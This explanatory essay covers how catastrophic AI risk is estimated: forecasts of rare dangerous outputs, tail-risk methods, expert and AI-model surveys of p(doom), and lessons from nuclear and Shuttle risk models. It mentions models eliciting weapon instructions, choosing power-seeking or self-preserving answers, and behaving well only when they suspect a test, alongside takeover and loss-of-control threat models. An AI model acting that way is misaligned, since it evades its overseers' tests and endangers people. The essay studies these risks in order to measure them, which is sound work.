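Suppose a developer sends an AI model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which still allows three million failures in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same requests by measuring how close each one comes to getting a dangerous response.

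AI models choose their words partly at random, so a request that doesn't produce an unwanted behaviour the first time may produce it on the thousandth attempt. Researchers call the chance that a request produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of one specific answer directly. They then extrapolate from the requests with the highest probabilities to the larger number of requests that users will send, much as insurers extrapolate to losses larger than any on record.

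The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. If p is the elicitation probability of the most dangerous request, the method assumes that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

| Number of requests | −ln p for the most dangerous one | Elicitation probability | Source |
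|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% | Forecast |

A developer who saw only the test results might think the model was safe. Jones and colleagues forecast by fitting a line to the ten highest values in the test set, so a few unusual requests can shift the forecast.

Researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with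 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. The researchers' method did better in a second experiment, on whether different developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of five percentage points.

These results are useful to a developer deciding how much testing to do, but they cover a fairly easy case. The test requests and the later ones came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their methods when one fails. The largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, and going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests would be a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the same line could extend that far, but checking that would take close to a billion requests.

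The method also needs some test requests with a measurable chance of producing the behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes an attempt to do without them. The aim is to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action from an AI model's internal workings, even if nobody can find an input that causes one.

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. The method starts with a probability distribution over likely inputs, rather than a single input, and calculates how each layer changes that distribution. The simplest version approximates the distribution at every layer with a bell curve in many dimensions. The final layer is a "catastrophe detector" that labels the model's action as catastrophic or not, and the probability it assigns to "catastrophic" is the estimate.

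Such a calculation can produce probabilities far too small to test. In the centre's example, an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active, and each is active 1 time in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is 1 in 10^40. If they are always active together, it is 1 in 100, so the estimate depends almost entirely on understanding how the features are related.

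The method's main attraction is that it might catch an AI model that behaves well only because it suspects a test. The Alignment Research Center expects such a model to occasionally mistake a test for real use and misbehave. These mistakes might be too rare for testers to find, but they would still make the model's estimated probability of catastrophe higher than an honest model's. So far this is mostly a research plan. In the centre's experiments, the new methods had not beaten importance sampling, a standard technique that tests the most likely failures more often and then corrects for doing so. The centre also does not know how to build a catastrophe detector that works well enough.

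A developer who could perfectly forecast a model's behaviour would still have to estimate how much harm it would cause. In some of their experiments, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as dangerous if it contained a particular keyword, which does not show that the answer would help anyone build a working weapon. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts 100 dangerous answers a year. If one in 50 goes to someone who wants to hurt people, and one in 100 of those people could carry out the instructions, the answers would lead to an average of 0.02 attacks a year. The model would add even less risk if the attackers could have found the instructions elsewhere. But a single answer that helped a skilled group release a pathogen could do more damage than all the others combined. Developers cannot measure attackers' intentions and skills by sending more requests to an AI model, so they usually have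 to rely on expert judgement.

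## Forecasts of catastrophe by experts and AI models

The public often hears expert judgement about an AI catastrophe as one person's estimate, as in the CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). People in the industry call such a number p(doom), a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or something close to it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains the term and says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Researchers can still ask many people the same question, specifying the outcome and preferably a deadline, and study how the answers differ.

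### Tournaments, panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a "persuasion tournament" on existential risk from June to October 2022. Hadshar, in a summary written with the Institute, reports that 169 forecasters took part. Some were experts on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on shorter-term questions. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the medians were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

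Debate did little to close the gap. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may come from people's general outlook rather than what they know about AI. The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, and its numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

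The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts every few months. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median answers as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts also gave forecasts under two assumptions about progress. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the medians are 0.08%, 1% and 2% for the same three dates. If it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, they are 1%, 5% and 10%. The medians don't reflect the great deal of uncertainty in the forecasts. An earlier working paper on the panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg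 and colleagues, 2025), found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

A much larger group answered a vaguer question in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The survey asked AI researchers how likely further progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, without specifying a time frame. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

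The most alarming estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. Each expert rated only risks within their expertise, assigning probabilities to five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. With "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed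 above 5%.

### Asking the AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models. It uses the four models that score highest on an index of AI capability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch, two came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The dashboard shows the median of the four forecasts.

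For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, the launch figures were 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These imply that the risk per year rises about fourteenfold after the first year, doubles after 2030, and falls by more than half after 2050. The AI models' forecasts for the later dates were well above the human panel's, and those for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

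In November 2026, Kauk gave 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question that the 1,321 researchers had answered. The models had no web access. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. When he asked for the most likely cause, 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI.

### How much depends on the cut-off

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
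|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, AI experts (2022) | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, AI experts (2022) | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel (2026) | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2050 | 2% |
| Expert panel (2026) | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| AIRO, four AI models (2026) | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2050 | 6% |
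| AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% median, 16.2% mean |
| 241 AI models (2026) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 10% median |
| Delphi experts (2025) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or equivalent | 2030 | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |

The two rows for the expert panel come from the same survey and have the same deadline, but the median answer is 31 times higher when the threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion instead of a tenth of humanity. In the tournament, AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of about six on catastrophe and eight on extinction. Quoting two of these numbers without their definitions can therefore make forecasters appear to disagree more than those two groups did.

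This explains much of the gap between the Delphi figure of a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and the panel's 0.3%. The panel gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 16% by 2031, which is in the same range as the Delphi figures for the worst risks. The two forecasts could be compatible even on death tolls alone. The panel's threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 800 times the Delphi threshold of a million people, so both answers would fit a single Pareto curve with an exponent of 0.64. That is a very heavy tail, but nobody has the data to rule it out.

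The money threshold probably matters more than the death threshold. Losses of $100 billion are smaller than the $171 billion that insurers worldwide can expect to pay for catastrophes in an average year. At $8 million per life, $100 billion is equivalent to 12,500 deaths, so the Delphi scale puts outcomes that differ by a factor of 80 on the same level. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not match, that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to picture, and that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line.

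The 18 risks also can't be added up. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 10% if they all described the same few disasters. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability and warn against inferring a high one. Their categories overlap, since an AI model that helps someone build a bioweapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

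Definitions cannot explain everything, though. The 1,321 researchers all read the same words, and their answers still covered most of the scale.

### Wording and answer format

Some of that spread may arise because the question sets no deadline. A researcher who thinks the risk is 0.1% a year would put it at about 10% over a century and 63% over a millennium, and could reasonably give either figure in answer to a question about "future AI advances". "Severe disempowerment" is also open to interpretation. The Scientific American news article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the framing of the question.

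AI researchers seem less concerned about extinction when the question doesn't mention it. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. They summarise the result in the title of the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. This is consistent with a median estimate of 5%, because someone can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about surveillance, which they may regard as nearly certain. But it is a good reason not to treat the 5% as a measure of how alarmed the profession is.

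The scale on which people answer could also affect their estimates. A person who considers extinction practically impossible may write "1%" because it is the smallest whole number above zero. Asked to complete the phrase "1 in …", the same person might write a million, which is a probability 10,000 times lower. Percentages make it hard to distinguish between very small probabilities, where most of the disagreement about catastrophes lies. Kauk told the AI models to use as many decimal places as they needed, which should reduce this problem.

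Even the Institute has had trouble with question formats. In 2025 it asked its panel what share of panelists would, in 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress. The average expert said 23% would choose "rapid". The Institute first reported this as a probability, although an expert who felt sure that progress would be slow could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. It changed the wording after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post.

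### Mean or median

The researchers' mean of 16.2% is more than three times their median of 5%, and both are correct summaries of the same answers. Five answers of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would have almost the same mean and median. A third summary, the geometric mean, is found by multiplying the five answers and taking the fifth root, which gives 3.5% for this example.

Each summary is sensitive to different people's forecasts. If the most worried person's forecast rose from 55% to 90%, the mean would rise to 23% and the median would not change. If the least worried person's forecast fell from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.9%, while the other two would barely change. Real forecasting groups face this choice with even fewer people. Three members of one group gave 10%, 2% and 0.8% for accidental biological or chemical disasters. Samotsvety (2024) used a geometric mean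 to combine these into 2.6%, whereas the ordinary mean is 4.3%.

The mean is the natural choice for expected loss. An analyst who finds five experts equally credible should average their probabilities, just as the analyst unsure of activity B's frequency averaged 100 deaths a year and one death a year. The median ignores how high the largest estimates are, and would stay at 5% even if the top two experts had both said 100%. But some people who answer 50% may only mean that they have no idea, and the mean counts those answers in full. The choice also affects comparisons between exercises, because the Delphi figures are means while those from the panel and AIRO are medians.

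### Why tiny probabilities are hard to score

Forecasters normally earn trust by being right, but this works less well for events with a probability near zero than for elections. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The probability that none of the events occurs is about 5% if the first forecaster is right and 74% if the second is. If none occurs, that is useful evidence, favouring the lower forecast by about 15 to one. But it would hardly help distinguish the second forecaster from a third who gave each event a 0.01% chance, because the probability of no events under that forecast is 97%.

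Nobody has 300 independent questions about global catastrophes either. Forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 concern the same world and mostly the same dangers, so they will tend to be right or wrong together.

The Brier score, a common scoring rule, barely distinguishes between small probabilities. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. When a rare event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.0001 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000001. When an everyday event does happen, a forecaster who gave it 70% scores 0.09 and one who gave it 60% scores 0.16. The gap between those last two scores is as large as the combined gap from about 700 of the rare events, so a forecaster could build an excellent record while being wrong about small probabilities by a factor of ten.

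Extinction questions can also give forecasters a reason to bet low, because nobody will be left to score them if they are wrong. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* relays a complaint about the forecasting site Metaculus, where some users joke about doing this.

### Does agreement among AI models count as evidence?

AI models now have a good record on ordinary questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark, which uses questions about economic data, conflicts and current events. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replies in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone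 and rarely updated them. The Institute had acknowledged that the comparison gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

A more direct objection to independence is that the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price for questions drawn from prediction markets. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price, after correcting for the number of tests. A system can match skilled humans on such questions largely by staying close to what other people already think.

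No one has published an equally trustworthy market price for extinction, but many surveys exist. Of the explanations Kauk collected, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. He thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by developers' training. AIRO's models can also find published forecasts by searching the web.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasters have errors with a correlation of r, their average is worth as much as

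n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. With 241 AI models and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 10. With a correlation of 0.5, it is two. Nobody knows the true correlation, because nobody knows the right answer, and the narrow spread cannot reveal it. If every model had absorbed the same mistaken survey, they would agree perfectly.

Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive AI models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same best guess but a range with a higher upper end. Stronger models might assess the danger more accurately, or their estimates might reflect more of the writing by people who worry about it. Kauk suggests testing this by withholding published estimates from the training data and seeing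 whether the answers persist. Until someone does that, the agreement is weak evidence about the risk, and the 10% figure should not count as independent evidence alongside the human surveys.

### The case for using them anyway

People who make decisions about AI already act on such probabilities, whether or not they write them down. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of US national security practitioners by the think tank IST, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. An analyst who refuses to give a number usually ends up assessing risk as if the catastrophe were impossible, a view that every forecaster group described here would reject.

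Comparisons between estimates may also be more reliable than the absolute estimates. If an expert's estimates are all five times too high, the ratio between any two is still right. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity on the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% assuming AI had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The increase amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. A government could doubt the 0.3% figure and still decide to watch for those abilities.

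Researchers can also make forecasts more testable by tying them to earlier events. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simple networks of questions about AI risk and looked for the questions whose answers would be most informative. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk by 2100 at 5%, and expects to raise this to 15% if some warning sign appears by 2030 or lower it to 2.5% if not. To be consistent, the forecaster must give the sign a 20% chance of appearing. In 2030, anyone can check whether it appeared and whether the forecaster revised the estimate as expected.

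Some decisions do not require the forecasters to agree. The panel's estimate for slow progress, a 0.08% chance by 2030 that AI kills a tenth of humanity, implies about 640,000 expected deaths. Its estimate for rapid progress, 1%, implies 8 million. Either would justify a cheap safeguard that removed even 1% of the risk. Halting AI development for several years would cost far more, so the difference between 0.08% and 1% could matter a great deal to that decision.

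## Errors and omissions in risk models

An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% could be too high or too low. If a calculation gives one in a billion, the true probability could be far higher, but it can't be lower by an amount that matters. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much difference this asymmetry makes.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

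Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that a safety report's argument is sound. The report can give only the probability of X assuming A. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the report calculates one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would imply a one-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is about 1,000 times the report's figure. If the catastrophe then happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to one that the argument had been flawed.

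A flaw rate of one in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of doses wrong, even though an arithmetic error can kill a patient.

An estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin had the wrong theory when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model of the explosion left out a reaction, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the four to eight they expected. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another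 used metric ones.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. A 1999 analysis put the risk that one collider would start converting the planet into "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

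That collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a flaw in its safety case. The, case relied on the Earth's survival so far, which every surviving observer would see however dangerous the universe was. Ord and colleagues count this as a proven flaw in an official safety argument. The example is weaker than it looks, because the corrected bound on the risk was lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion per year, and because Thomas, replying to the anthropic shadow argument, suggests that survivors can treat their survival as evidence.

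Physicists gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider would not produce dangerous black holes. Any black holes it made should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have done damage. If they could lose their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument applies if the one before it fails, so together they are much stronger than any one alone, provided they do not share a mistaken assumption.

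*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10^-40. That figure is credible under the formula only if the chance of a flaw in the argument, multiplied by the risk given a flaw, is also below 10^-40, and no human argument is nearly that reliable.

The risk of disaster given a flaw in the safety argument is the hardest number to defend in Ord and colleagues' paper. They calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, the risk given failure would have to be below 0.15%. They thought assuming so low a figure would be bold. But a failed proof of safety does not create a way for the disaster to happen, and someone who thought the disaster very unlikely before reading the report could reasonably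 put the risk well below 0.15%. The size of the flaw also matters, and the figures on retractions and doses count mistakes of every size. If an arithmetic slip makes an estimate of one in a billion ten times too low, the correct figure is one in 100 million, which is still tiny.

To the objection that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also accept that their own argument may be flawed, but even if there were a 90% chance of that, the estimate in the first example would rise from one in a billion to about one in 10 million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the objection for AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". The formula adds little to a forecast as high as 5% and matters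 most when a developer reports that a catastrophe is almost impossible.

### Reactors after 1975

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex machine. The team, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, used fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from a fault to its possible outcomes. They estimated the chance of a core meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought their probabilities could be off by a factor of five.

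By then, reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, that record could exclude only meltdown rates above 1.5% per reactor-year. The study's figure was 300 times lower, so confidence in that figure depended almost entirely on the risk model.

In March 1979, less than four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The United States had between 50 and 100 reactors in that period, so the study implied only a 1% to 2% chance of a meltdown by that date. The estimate looks better over a longer period, because US reactors ran for roughly 4,500 reactor-years between the study and mid-2024 with no other meltdown. At the study's rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was 20%. The observed rate of one in 4,500 is within the study's factor-of-five uncertainty range.

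One accident is very little evidence, though, because it is consistent with any rate from about one in 180,000 to one in 800. Operators also changed their plants after 1979. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was of a type the study did not cover.

The record is even less informative about the worst accidents. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 study described an accident that would kill 3,400 people. After polling experts, US officials estimated its probability at about one in a million per reactor per year, and conceded that the true figure would always be unknown. The largest accident in the 1975 study would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, with a probability of about one in a billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, and thousands of reactor-years without such an accident are too few to show which is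 closer to the truth.

The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the agency's historian, describes how the 1975 report was received and how its method was later used. A review committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and objected to the "soothing tones" of a summary that left out how uncertain the numbers were. The NRC disavowed the summary. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later restored the method's standing, because the report had named small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. By 1982 the NRC was using such assessments to set priorities for inspections and research.

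The best defence of probabilistic assessment is that the study correctly showed engineers where to look, even if its totals were too low. Its summary used the same numbers to reassure the public that reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people, a claim that was much harder to support.

Critics have also disputed the inputs to later assessments. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* argues that these assessments assume plants always follow safety rules and have no design faults, although each year plants report more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems. If builders installed a plant's pumps and valves incorrectly, a risk estimate based on the usual failure rates for those parts can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

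### The Shuttle before and after Challenger

In the early 1980s, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about one in 100, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011). A later study by a NASA safety office estimated that the real risk had been one in nine on each of the first nine flights and one in ten on each of the next 16. Challenger broke apart on the last of those 16 flights, in January 1986. The previous 24 Shuttle flights had succeeded, according to National Research Council records.

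The table shows how well each estimate fits that record.

| Estimated risk per flight | Chance of 24 successes | Chance of 24 successes, then a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Managers: 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.001% |
| Engineers: 1 in 100 | 79% | 0.8% |
| Later NASA study: 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | 7% | 0.7% |

The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not rule out a risk as high as one in eight, although they seemed to support the managers' estimate. The loss of Challenger made that estimate more than 700 times less credible relative to either the engineers' estimate or the later one. The record up to and including Challenger fits those two estimates about equally well. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

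The higher estimate therefore comes from a risk model. According to the abstract of *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA analysts used their latest risk model and knowledge from 30 years of flights to calculate the risk at earlier milestones, starting with the first flight. They could include dangers that nobody had recognised at the time.

The managers' figure, by contrast, was not a failure of quantification, because NASA had largely given up probabilistic assessment during the Apollo programme and relied on careful design and engineering judgement. After Challenger, a presidential commission told it to review how it assessed risk. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out, but somebody still had to decide whether to launch. A rough estimate of one in 100 would have informed that decision far better than the managers' confident estimate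 of one in 100,000.

### Leaving room for unlisted causes

Some of the Shuttle's dangers were missing from everyone's list. Risk analysts can allow for this with a leak term, which is the probability that harm happens by a route the risk model doesn't include. In the OR rule, it acts as one more route:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p_leak)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero in their AI risk models for simplicity, and do not claim to have included every path. For an ordinary crime, this has little effect on the estimated loss. In the earlier ransomware example, two routes gave an attacker a combined probability of 0.3 of gaining administrator rights. A leak of 0.05 raises this probability to 0.335 and the expected loss from $15 million to about $16.8 million a year.

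For a rare catastrophe, causes left out of the model (the "leak") can account for nearly all of the risk. If a disaster has two known routes, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, and unknown routes add one in 10,000, the unknown routes make up about 98% of the risk. Better estimates for the two known routes would then do almost nothing to improve the estimate of the total.

The AND rule can also miss paths to harm, because a step that looked necessary may not be. For example, a criminal who fails to lock a company's files might threaten to publish them instead.

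Risk models can also omit whole scenarios. An omitted scenario with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would add $100 million a year to expected loss, nearly seven times the total in the ransomware example. That disaster has a 99.9% chance of not happening in a given decade, so comparing the forecast with a decade of actual losses would almost never reveal the omission.

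Kaplan and Garrick's category for "other" scenarios serves the same purpose as a leak term, and analysts likewise have to decide what value to give it. They could check what share of past incidents followed a route no one had listed. If eight out of 100 did, 8% is a reasonable starting point for the share among similar incidents, but the share could be much higher among the most severe ones, since analysts have seen fewer of those.

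Another option is to require a safety margin, which Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) discuss for systems such as spacecraft and reactors in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. The early Shuttle flights suggest that a new technology might need a margin of about a factor of ten. The later NASA estimate of their risk was about ten times the engineers' original one, so a programme willing to accept a true risk of one in 100 would have needed a calculated risk of one in 1,000.

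Nuclear engineers can give reasons to think their list of accident sequences is nearly complete. The 1975 team argued that they had identified every important source of radioactivity in a plant, that a large release required the fuel to melt, and that they understood the physics of melting. They admitted that this didn't prove they had found every sequence. AI developers can't make a comparable argument, because no single physical event is necessary for every AI catastrophe.

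### Barriers that fail together

Suppose an AI developer relies on three barriers to stop dangerous behaviour, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose a shared cause defeats all three 0.1% of the time, while each barrier's total failure rate stays at 1%. All three then fail together about one time in 1,000.

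Reliability engineers often describe this with β, the share of each barrier's failures that come from the shared cause. If q is the failure rate of one barrier, the chance that all three fail is roughly

βq + ((1 − β)q)³

| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | All three barriers fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |

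A team that tested each barrier separately would measure a 1% failure rate in every row. To have any confidence in the top row, the team would have to test the barriers together. By the rule of three, they would need 300,000 of these tests without a joint failure just to rule out the second row. Adding a fourth barrier that the same cause defeats would barely change the bottom row, but halving the frequency of the shared cause would nearly halve the risk.

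The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 reactor safety study devoted an appendix to failures that share a cause, and they remain a problem for risk models. In 2011, a tsunami knocked out backup power at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. An analyst who treated the meltdowns as independent, each with a one-in-20,000 chance in a given year, would have put the chance of all three happening in the same year at one in 8 trillion.

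Uncertainty about AI capabilities can have a similar effect. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and analysts think the next AI model is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 10% chance. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the ten averages gives a 0.1% chance that the attack works. But a strong model will probably be strong at every step, so the attack would work 35% of the time with a strong model, and the overall chance is about 17%. Jackson and colleagues expect capabilities to be correlated, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

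Ignoring dependence can also make a risk look too large. In the ransomware example, the two routes to administrator rights had probabilities of 0.2 and 0.125, which gave a combined probability of 0.3 when treated as independent. If the companies with stolen passwords are the same ones that neglect to update their software, the second route adds little, and the combined probability could be as low as 0.2.

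Analysts can add a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, to the network as a variable with arrows to every step it affects. If they don't know the cause, they can use a copula, a mathematical function that makes factors tend to rise and fall together without changing the range of values for each one. Touzet and colleagues include copulas among tools that AI risk modellers could adopt. Murray and colleagues decided against using them in their cyber study to keep it simple.

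Analysts who include links between risk factors in a model have to estimate them. Five factors have ten possible pairs, and ten factors have 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence and rarely justify it, but they warn that a guessed correlation can add more uncertainty than it removes. When analysts have no data on a link, it would be more honest to report the result both with and without that link.

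### Harm with no triggering event

The formula for expected annual loss starts with a number of attempts. Fault trees and event trees also need an event, such as a burst pipe or a malicious email. Some harms people fear from AI may have no such starting point.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two types of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken institutions until society collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

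An invented example shows why a risk model can miss the second type. Suppose a country can survive any shock that costs less than $1 trillion, larger shocks come once in 1,000 years on average, and halving the size of a shock doubles its frequency. Ten changes, such as a flood of fake news or heavy reliance on one AI supplier, each reduce the largest shock the country can survive by 20%. After all ten, that limit is about $107 billion, and fatal shocks come about once in 107 years. An assessor who reviewed each change separately would see the risk rise by 25% each time, from a very low starting point, even though the ten changes together multiply it by more than nine.

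The final shock might be a banking crisis unrelated to AI, which a list of scenarios would probably include as a costly but survivable event. Beard and colleagues say that catastrophes in general tend to combine an initial disaster, a collapse that spreads it and a failure to respond. Most studies still assess threats such as pandemics and nuclear war one at a time.

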